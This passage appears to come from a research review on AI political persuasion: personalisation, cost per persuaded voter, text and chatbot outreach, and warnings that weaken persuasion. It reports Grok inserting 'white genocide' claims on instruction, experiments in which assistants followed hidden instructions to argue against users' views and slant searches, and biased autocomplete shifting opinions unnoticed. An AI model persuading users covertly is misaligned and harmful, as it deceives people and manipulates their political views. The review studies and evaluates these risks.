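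Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of using personal data in their 2025 experiments on British political issues, which had a far larger sample. In the first, they told the chatbot the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In the other two, they used such information, along with nine demographic and political facts, to train the chatbot or to choose among its draft replies. On average, the three methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and none added more than a point. Since a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, personal data made it about 5% more persuasive.

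This comparison doesn't measure the effect of adaptation, because the chatbots without personal data could also respond to what participants said. People who explain their views to a chatbot give it much of what a data file would contain, which may be why the file added so little. Adaptation may partly explain why conversations worked better than written messages, but the conversations also had room for more facts. Researchers could isolate the effect of adaptation by giving some participants replies that the chatbot had written for somebody else with similar opinions.

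Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, combined tailoring and adaptation. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. They gave the chatbot the moral values each participant had rated as important and instructed it to appeal to them. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 SD, depending on the measure, but a week later the effects were smaller and no longer reliably different from zero. They acknowledge that, without a group that had a generic conversation, they can't tell how much the appeal to values contributed.

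Participants warmed more towards transgender people when the chatbot's arguments were closer to their own values. But participants were not randomly assigned to closer or looser matches. In about nine out of ten conversations the chatbot relied most on fairness, whatever the participant cared about, so a close match often meant that the participant already cared about fairness. The analysis adjusted for that and for ideology, but people whose values fit the chatbot's usual argument may also differ in other ways.

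### Whether better data would help

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts, when psychological traits might have worked better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that richer data and better methods might produce an advantage, but pointed out that campaigns have data on age, race and party, and seldom have personality scores.

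*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in persuasive dialogues, offers some support for the objection. Models were much more persuasive when they could see the other party's full profile. But another language model scored the results, and it may have scored visible tailoring higher than a real listener would.

Real data also contains errors. In the invented example where young and old people respond very differently, targeting does worse than the best single advertisement once the campaign gets more than 44% of ages wrong. Where they respond similarly, the threshold is only a third. Guesses about someone's personality from their browsing could easily be wrong that often.

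Even accurate, detailed personal data doesn't guarantee more influence. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had a summary of a long survey about the person's life and personality, another remembered earlier conversations, and a third had neither. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first session, people with either personalised version were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less inclined to take its advice than people with the third version, though the gap later narrowed.

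The data may not have caused that initial reluctance, because on the first day the version with memory had nothing to remember, though it already had instructions to personalise its replies. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot they have just started using seems to know them. The chatbots gave advice rather than arguing for a political position, so the study is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

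### Winning attention

Experiments with paid participants can't show whether a relevant message is more likely to make somebody stop scrolling. Personalisation could therefore increase the number of people who read a message even if it hardly changes the effect on each reader, and that would matter most where attention is scarce.

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested personalisation with live advertisements on Meta's platforms in Britain. Language models wrote advertisements for a newspaper's travel article, some for a general audience and others for women, men, young adults or older adults. Personalised versions did not get significantly more likes, shares or comments overall. Among older adults, a version in a style meant to suit them got significantly fewer of these responses.

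In most groups, the best personalised version cost less per response than the general one. The difference was largest among young adults, at 10 cents compared with 13, so the same budget would buy 30% more responses. If those responses were worth as much as any others, the gain would be much larger than the 5% that personal data added to chatbots' persuasiveness. But each version reached only 500 to 800 people, and Meta's software chose whom to show it to within each test group, so the wording alone may not explain the difference.

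The wording also changed who saw the advertisements. When El Fraihi and colleagues set no target audience, 63% of the people who saw a version without text were men. Text in a style meant for women reduced men's share to 54%. One version for young adults raised their share from 41% to 49%, but two of the three versions for older adults cut their share from 14% to 8%. Meta's software predicts who will respond to an advertisement, and it apparently rated those two versions as less relevant to older adults.

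Liking an advertisement also doesn't show that someone has changed their opinion. The people most likely to respond to a tailored political advertisement may be those who already agree with it, which would help a campaign raise money but persuade few new supporters. Stated preferences are not enough evidence either. In a separate survey by El Fraihi and colleagues, men, women and young adults preferred the general advertisement, but it got no more responses than the others when it ran. A better test would randomly assign voters to see tailored or general political advertisements in their ordinary feeds and later survey everyone, including those who scrolled past.

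## What it costs to get AI persuasion in front of people

A campaign that wants voters to talk to a chatbot must spend money to get them to start. According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, reach varies far more than persuasiveness. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message that reaches a huge audience will therefore usually change more minds than an excellent one with a typical audience.

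In other research too, reach varies much more than persuasiveness. In the debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinion by about 13 points and ordinary survey participants by about 5, so the strongest persuaders were less than three times as effective as the weakest. Guinaudeau (2025) drew a large random sample of American TikTok videos from October 2024 and October 2025 and found that attention was extremely concentrated on a small group of producers. Political videos made up 1% of the content and 3% of the viewing, so the average political video got about three times as much viewing as the average video.

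The argument may not hold where reach and persuasiveness work against each other, as *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker, 2012) found for commercial video advertisements. People in that study saw either a product's advertisement or an unrelated one, and the advertisements with the most views increased people's desire to buy the least. The argument would also fail if one format were a hundred times as persuasive as another. A chatbot that holds someone's attention for several minutes might be that much more persuasive than an advertisement most people ignore, and the best-known estimate of what AI persuasion costs depends on assuming that it is.

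### The price of a persuaded voter

That estimate comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran two survey experiments with a total of 10,417 participants and then estimated what the same persuasion would cost in a real campaign. The table shows how many percentage points the chatbot and the campaign advertisements moved opinion in the second experiment.

| Issue | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
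| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Opposing a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people's use of restrooms | 6.0 | 9.8 |

Across the three issues, the average difference between the two formats was 0.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0. Neither format was clearly better once people were paying attention, so the cost of persuading a voter depends mainly on the cost of getting their attention.

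Chen and colleagues based their cost estimates for both formats on the first experiment, which used the teacher's film. They put the film's effect on support for the tuition policy at 13 points at first and about 5 after five weeks. Their detailed results for that question show nearly 16 points at first and 7 after five weeks, and the lower figures are closer to the average of all three policy questions they asked. Using 7 points instead of 5 would cut the estimated cost of both formats by more than a quarter, and the same format would still cost less.

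People watch a YouTube advertisement less carefully than a video in a paid survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the film's effect would remain a day after people saw it as an advertisement they couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers chose 1%, because field experiments usually find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. One per cent of the film's 5-point effect is 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 who see the advertisement. Practitioners said a thousand views cost about $50 during the 2024 campaign, so persuading one person would cost about $100. At Google's price of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, it would cost $5 to $16.

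The researchers estimated the cost of a conversation for three ways of recruiting people. They advertised the chatbot on Meta's platforms, first without payment and then with a $1 reward, and they calculated the cost of hiring people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. They assumed that conversations would have the full lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so persuading one voter would take 20 conversations.

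| Recruitment | People who saw the ad | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | 14,523 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad, $1 reward | 8,253 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The published version of the study gives almost the same range, $48 to $75, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026). A "vote" here means a person who comes to support a policy, which is easier to achieve than changing someone's vote for president.

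The AI cost about 5 cents per conversation. With free AI, the unpaid Meta conversations would have cost $3.63 each instead of $3.68, so falling AI prices can do very little to make this kind of persuasion cheaper.

People who came from Meta also typed less in their conversations than people in the experiments did. The table counts any conversation in which the person typed at least one statement. In the paid test, 59% of the people who opened the chat typed nothing, and only 73 people made two or more statements. Counting only those 73 people raises the cost from $53 to about $73 a vote.

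### Changing the discounts

Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect to 1% of its value in the survey but left the chatbot's at 100%. They acknowledge both assumptions, which together make a conversation 100 times as persuasive as an advertisement, even though the experiments had found the two about equal. The next table applies each discount to both formats.

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Advertisement, cost per vote | Chatbot, cost per vote |
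|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 60% (highest expert answer) | $1.70 | $80–123 |
| 14% (median expert answer) | $7 | $340–530 |
| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The published comparison uses the bottom row for the advertisement's cost and the top row for the chatbot's. With the median expert's answer, advertisements cost about $7 a vote, much less than a chatbot does even when its effect isn't discounted. If both formats lose the same share of their effect, a chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much per vote, whatever that share is. If advertisements keep only 1% of their effect, a chatbot must keep at least 48% of its own to be cheaper with Prolific recruits, and at least 74% with unpaid recruits from Meta.

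It makes sense to discount the chatbot less, because someone who answers a chatbot has read at least part of what it wrote, whereas someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may be looking away. But applying no discount is hard to defend. When Chen and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people from Meta. Hedrih adds that people who know they are in a scientific study may see an AI as more neutral than they otherwise would.

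The prices also came from different points in the election cycle. The $50 for YouTube was an election-year price, but the Meta tests took place in February and March 2025, when few campaigns were competing for space. Reaching a thousand accounts in the unpaid test cost about $14. In the 2020 campaign, political advertisers on Facebook and Instagram paid about $25 per thousand views. At that price, and with one view per account, an unpaid conversation would have cost about $6.70 and a vote about $134, which is more than the $100 for advertisements even with the two discounts Chen and colleagues chose. A crowded campaign raises the price of inviting people to a chatbot as well as the price of showing them an advertisement.

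Evidence from real elections suggests that $7 a vote is too low an estimate for a presidential race. The median expert's 14% implies a lasting effect of 0.7 points per advertisement, above the upper limit of Kalla and Broockman's estimate for late campaign contact. Social media advertising yields 14 net votes per $1,000 and television about six, so a vote costs roughly $70 to $170.

A fair comparison must also use the chatbot's effect on votes for president. Lin and colleagues' chatbots raised stated support for a candidate by 1.4 to 2.1 points. If a third of that increase lasted, each vote would cost about $340 to $790, at $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation. Counting net votes, as the social media estimate does, could halve that cost, but it would still be higher than the advertisements'. These figures are very uncertain, but they don't support the idea that inviting people to chat is the cheaper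 method.

### How far opt-in chatbots can scale

A low cost per vote is of limited use if a campaign can win only a few votes at that cost. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would win 5,500 votes under Chen and colleagues' assumptions. Those votes would be spread over the whole country, so a campaign in a single state could win only a small fraction of them. YouTube estimates that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people, which would bring 21,000 votes if ads won 1% as many votes per person as the conversations.

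Meta could supply far more conversations than Prolific. In the paid test, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, it would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes, and cost around $4.2 million.

Chen and colleagues conclude that advertisements are much easier to scale, but the 57,000 votes from Meta exceed the 21,000 from YouTube. Their conclusion holds only if advertisements work better than they assumed or fewer people respond on Meta, both of which are plausible. At the median expert's 14%, the same 42 million YouTube viewers would produce 294,000 votes. The response on Meta might well be lower for other organisations, because a university ran the advertisements and people answer survey invitations from universities more readily. A test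 on 8,253 people is also a weak basis for predicting how 130 million would behave.

The low response rate matters because a campaign could use the same screen time to show people its message instead of inviting them to a conversation. If 0.9% accept the invitation and those who accept move by 5 points, the average effect on everyone who sees the invitation is about 0.04 points. For showing everyone the message itself, the lowest expert estimate is 0.05 points and the median is 0.7.

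A campaign can put an AI-written article or advertisement in front of people without asking them to type anything, as a chatbot must. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written articles with chatbot conversations for reducing belief in election rumours, and the articles did about as well. However, human writers can also produce articles and advertisements.

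### Whether stronger models change the result

The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models have since outperformed advertisements in a very similar experiment. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models in August 2025. On average, the chatbots moved opinion on the tuition policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement, and on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9. All of these effects were measured immediately after the conversation or video.

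The chatbots had hardly improved, though, since five months earlier, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved the same two opinions by 20.3 and 12.5 points. On tuition, the advertisements' effect fell from 19.1 points to 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault stopped the new video from playing, so the researchers reweighted the earlier result of 9.7 points to match the new participants, which reduced it to 5.9. Comparing groups recruited months apart is risky, but the chatbots' new lead seems to come mostly from the lower figures for advertisements.

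The choice of model affects the cost. In a second experiment in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 points and Grok 4 by 10.7. If the same share of each effect lasted, a campaign using Claude would pay about a third less per vote than one using Grok.

A more persuasive model reduces the cost per vote only in proportion to its effect. Doubling the lasting effect of a conversation would cut the cost from $48–74 to $24–37 a vote. To match advertisements at $7 a vote, a conversation would need a lasting effect of 33 to 52 points, so about a third to a half of the people who typed a reply would have to change their minds and stay persuaded. If ten times as many people responded to the unpaid Meta advertisement, the cost would fall to about $8 a vote with no improvement in persuasiveness. Stronger models would help most if they made people more willing to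 start a conversation, which neither set of experiments measured.

### Cheaper ways to start a conversation

AI persuasion could reach people by text message. American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, and volunteers already use them to hold conversations with voters. A language model can take over the volunteers' side. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. A text also goes directly to a voter's phone, so no social media algorithm decides whether the voter sees it.

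The response to AI texts so far is about as low as on Meta. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* quotes Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that sells AI texting, as saying the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. At an assumed 2 cents a text, a conversation would cost about $2 and a vote about $41, again assuming the full 5-point effect lasts. To match advertisements at $7 a vote, a text would have to cost about a third of a cent.

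Santalucia also said that 5 to 10% of people reply, and that 10 to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. So only 0.5 to 2% of recipients have a long conversation. But if the campaign had no volunteers to spare for these people, the whole effect of those conversations counts towards AI's marginal impact.

Response rates may fall as more campaigns adopt the method. Jessica Alter, who chairs an organisation that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. A Cleveland voter described getting up to five political texts a day. Even when people read the messages, the effects can be small. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes research in which texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, though this measures mobilisation and is weak evidence about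 persuasion.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI could put some of them off. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose this in the first message. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was just as persuasive as one that posed as a teacher from Texas, but the participants had already agreed to take part, whereas a voter can ignore an unexpected text. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) study how Americans and Britons judge such outreach and describe penalties both for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it. A campaign that uses AI might therefore need fewer volunteers but lose goodwill.

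Bailey and Torres expect AI voice agents to become routine in campaigns as well. An automated caller could phone thousands of people at once, so a campaign would no longer have to pay callers or recruit volunteers. The campaign would still need people to answer, and phone banks have been declining as landlines disappear. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion have used typed conversation, so the effect of a call is also uncertain.

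Replying in existing discussions costs less, because the people in them are already paying attention to the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that users call on chatbots to join public political arguments. One reply can also reach everyone else reading the thread, but they see only a single message, so any advantage of conversation doesn't apply to them. If attention is as concentrated elsewhere as Guinaudeau found on TikTok, most replies will have few readers unless they appear under a popular account's posts.

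Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to ask about politics. A company that wanted to persuade its own chatbot's users would not have to pay to recruit them, because they start the conversation themselves. We can learn little about that kind of influence from the low response to invitations on Meta. But in one field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion by an everyday assistant barely changed its users' views.

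## Persuasion by the chatbots people already use

The Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). People who trust an assistant with their taxes and travel plans may also trust what it writes about politics. Because they keep using it, the company that runs it could repeat a message to them for months.

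A company can change what its assistant writes by editing the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) quotes a reply in which Grok wrote that it was "instructed by my creators" to accept the genocide as real. Persuasion this clumsy is easy to notice, but covert persuasion, in which an assistant tries to change its users' minds without telling them, could be much harder to spot.

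### Eight weeks of covert argument

In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested covert persuasion in a field experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own AI assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. People who already used AI could import a file of preferences from their usual assistant, so the new one started with some information about them.

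For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks with the assistant, such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant that had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, which is regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. The other two groups used the assistant without that instruction. At the end, one of these two groups, made up of 632 people, also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

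The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when somebody asked about jobs or taxes. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected persuasion to be easy. Few Americans have firm opinions on it, and it relates to many everyday questions. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to the jobs that AI may eliminate.

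| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on an index of three questions | 0.034 SD (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, and it is not certain that the covert argument worked. As planned, Velez and colleagues tested only for movement in the intended direction and got P = 0.025, but a test for movement in either direction would have given about 0.05. They detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment, and the estimates did not grow over time.

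### Why the effect was so small

Four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income. After five weeks only a third had seen one, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's assistant. They estimate that reaching the same share of users without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the additions, the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

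Some mentions were too balanced to count as an argument. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had encountered at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect on the whole group by this increase gives an effect of 0.068 SD per person reached (interval 0 to 0.136). This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never encountered such an argument.

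Rarity therefore explains only part of the gap. The people reached moved only a fifth as far as those in the open conversation. If they had moved as far, the average for the whole group would have been about half of 0.36 SD, or 0.18 SD.

The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, which stayed on the subject and could answer objections. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 in the bottom third, but their views moved no further. However, a difference of about one brief conversation is a weak test of repetition.

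Forgetting may also have contributed. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but weeks could pass between a covert argument and the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance and people who talked about money that day may differ from the rest.

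### What users noticed

People in the covert group were more likely than those in the control group to feel that the assistant was biased (by 0.12 SD) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers, and that the risk would grow if its assistant argued harder. To check this, they generated openly persuasive replies to 437 real user messages and used a model trained to predict users' preferences to compare them with the covert replies. The model scored the covert reply higher in 67% of cases.

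The commercial penalty looks small, however. Users' ratings changed by little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and their trust in the assistant did not fall. The covert group also sent about as many messages as everyone else, although the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. In an ordinary market, users might leave sooner, or they might put up with some bias in a product that otherwise works well.

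Independent auditors might notice covert persuasion before users do. It has to appear in the assistant's replies, so auditors could send the same questions every week and look for a sudden change in the answers.

### How far the result carries

Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to work less well on more contested issues, where people hold firmer opinions and conversations offer fewer openings for it. On their platform, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Paying participants and suggesting questions to them probably also produced more openings than ordinary use would.

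Other features of the experiment may have made the measured effect smaller than it would be in practice. A less cautious company could have its assistant raise the subject more often, or promote a general political outlook that bears on many more conversations. It could also train the model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, such training made a small model about 50% more persuasive. Participants had also used the assistant for only a month, and had been told in the consent form that they might see persuasive content.

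The tenfold gap would probably be narrower if the researchers had measured both effects after a delay. They cancelled another survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, around 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate, 0.36 SD would fall to about 0.14, four times the covert effect, although the covert effect would presumably fade further too.

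A company can reach millions of people by adding a paragraph to a system prompt, so even a very small effect could be worth having. One percentage point, if the true effect is that large, would matter in a close vote. But in the experiment the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whereas a company promoting a cause would argue for the same side with everybody. Users who already agreed could not shift much further, so the average shift across all users would be smaller.

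### How often people ask chatbots about politics

A chatbot has the best opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in late September (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in only 0.01% of conversations. On Election Day in November, politics came up in about 10% of conversations and elections in more than 5% (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

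Estimates of how much chatbot use is political depend heavily on the definition of politics and on the chatbot. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* counted only conversations whose main subject was politics, which made up about 0.5% of Claude conversations in April and May. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research that classed 5 to 18% of queries as political, based on queries to Grok and conversations donated by ChatGPT users. Most of the political queries were requests for facts rather than judgments.

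A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed in mid-October said they were using chatbots for election information. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, puts the figure at 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of those users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide their vote.

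That 40% amounts to about 3% of all adults, or 6 to 7% of chatbot users. That share of users and Anthropic's 0.01% could both be right. If every user had 500 conversations during a campaign, and that 6 to 7% asked for help once each, their requests would make up about 0.013% of all conversations. Millions of Americans may have asked a chatbot to help them decide.

The people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more politically engaged than average, and Velez and colleagues expect them to be hard to persuade. But even an engaged voter may know almost nothing about a judicial race or ballot measure, and so may be easier to persuade there. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in these contests, and ordinary campaigns also persuade best in contests of this kind. The voter has no party label to go by, and the assistant may be the only source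 they consult.

Local primaries offer similar opportunities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the second round of the mayoral election and asked Claude for strategic advice. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Nothing suggests that anyone had biased the answer, but a company that wanted to favour one candidate could easily have biased it.

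### Biased answers

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot that tested how much an assistant can persuade people once the subject has come up. They randomly assigned 4,423 participants to one of two versions of the assistant and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and to steer web searches towards evidence for that view. The other gave a balanced account.

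The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. That is five times the effect of the covert argument about basic income and nearly half that of the open conversation, although the subjects and comparison groups differ. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, after nine. The researchers did not preregister the analysis of the pilot, but it suggests that persuasion can work when its aim is hidden, and that the main difficulty in the basic income experiment was getting a proper conversation on the subject.

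The pilot changed participants' beliefs about the evidence more than their views on policy. Participants with the one-sided assistant became less likely to think that scientists agree social media is harmful, and this difference was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. Their support for banning children under 16 from social media hardly changed. The change in beliefs might be enough for a company that only wanted people to worry less about its products.

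Omissions can bias an answer or leave voters poorly informed, even when everything in the answer is true. Lee describes an audit by States United, a non-profit organisation, that found no factual errors in ChatGPT's election answers in 2026. But ChatGPT left out the list of candidates in 89% of its replies to questions about candidates for governor. The audit provides no evidence of deliberate bias. People outside OpenAI can also slant ChatGPT's answers by manipulating the web pages it cites.

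### Biased writing suggestions

AI can influence people who never ask it a question. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft or revise text. Many email programs and word processors also suggest how to finish a sentence. An early experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, described in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), found that opinionated suggestions could change writers' views.

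Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two more experiments, published in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They asked 2,582 participants to write about social issues, and gave some of them an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, the people who had used the biased assistant expressed views closer to the AI's. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that this happened even when they ignored the suggestions, and that few people realised the AI was influencing them.

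*Reactive Writers* (2026) explains how this might work. People who write alone search their memories for things to say. When AI suggestions appear at the cursor, writers begin to judge and develop those ideas instead. Even a writer who rejects a suggestion has spent a moment thinking about it, and may have lost the thought that would have come next.

Writing suggestions avoid one problem that the covert assistant had in the field experiment, because the writer has already chosen the subject and is paying attention to it. But the experiments on these suggestions assigned people to write about social issues, just as other survey experiments assign people to talk about politics. How often users write about politics with suggestions switched on is unknown, and it may be as rare as asking a chatbot about an election. A field experiment could find out by giving slightly slanted suggestions to a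 random half of an email service's users for several weeks, though few ethics boards would approve it without the users' consent.

### What weakens AI persuasion

People discount arguments from a source they think is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, using 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants had a short conversation with ChatGPT intended to correct the misconception. Beforehand, some read that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

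This warning reduced the correction by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and a milder version without the photograph reduced it by 23%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the share who abandoned it completely fell from 34% to 22%. Those who received the stronger warning stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing more.

Most of the persuasive effect survived the warnings, but the part that was lost had corrected a false belief. Politicians who call chatbots biased may therefore make their supporters less open to accurate information as well as to manipulation. The warnings also reduced people's trust in AI in general and their willingness to use it again to test their opinions.

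A warning that doesn't mention parties may work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants that developers and users can instruct language models to persuade, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this short lesson reduced the change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference. Trust in AI did not fall significantly.

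The 48% figure may be too high. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points out of 100. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced that change by 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two methods weight the experiments and topics differently, and the percentage method may give more influence to topics on which the AI persuaded people little even without a warning.

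These warnings also don't always work. Costello and colleagues told people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and it still succeeded. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, warning people about the writing assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent their views from shifting. By contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's judgments when classifying tissue samples from fictitious patients. Warnings may help more when people can compare the AI's answer with something in front of them than when the AI supplies the thoughts they start from.

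Orchinik and Rand's participants also read the warning just before the conversation. A chatbot user who saw the same notice every day would probably stop reading it, and nobody has tested whether one lesson still protects people months later. The companies that run the assistants are best placed to show such a warning, but a company engaged in covert persuasion would have no reason to.

Labels that only identify a text as AI-generated have much less effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

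The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the effect with the label differed by only 0.1 points from the effect without it (interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. Chen and colleagues also found that a chatbot was no less persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI. An AI label identifies the author but gives readers no reason to suspect a motive, and describing the model as an expert may have made the message more credible. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, and readers who have since heard more about biased chatbots may react to the same label with more suspicion.

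## What happens when messages cost almost nothing to produce

Campaigns once had to pay people to write their messages, which limited how many they could send. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) argues that AI has made content cost almost nothing to produce, and that the resulting volume overwhelms people's attention. But where people already see more messages than they can absorb, extra messages can change opinion only by displacing others or by affecting how people judge the ones they see.

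### A hundred posts a day

Suppose a reader sees 100 posts a day from a pool of 10,000, all written by people. If AI adds 90,000 posts, the pool grows tenfold, but the reader still sees only 100 a day. How the platform chooses those 100 determines how many come from AI.

| How the platform chooses | Posts by people | Posts by AI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 90 |
| By engagement, if AI posts attract half as much | 18 | 82 |
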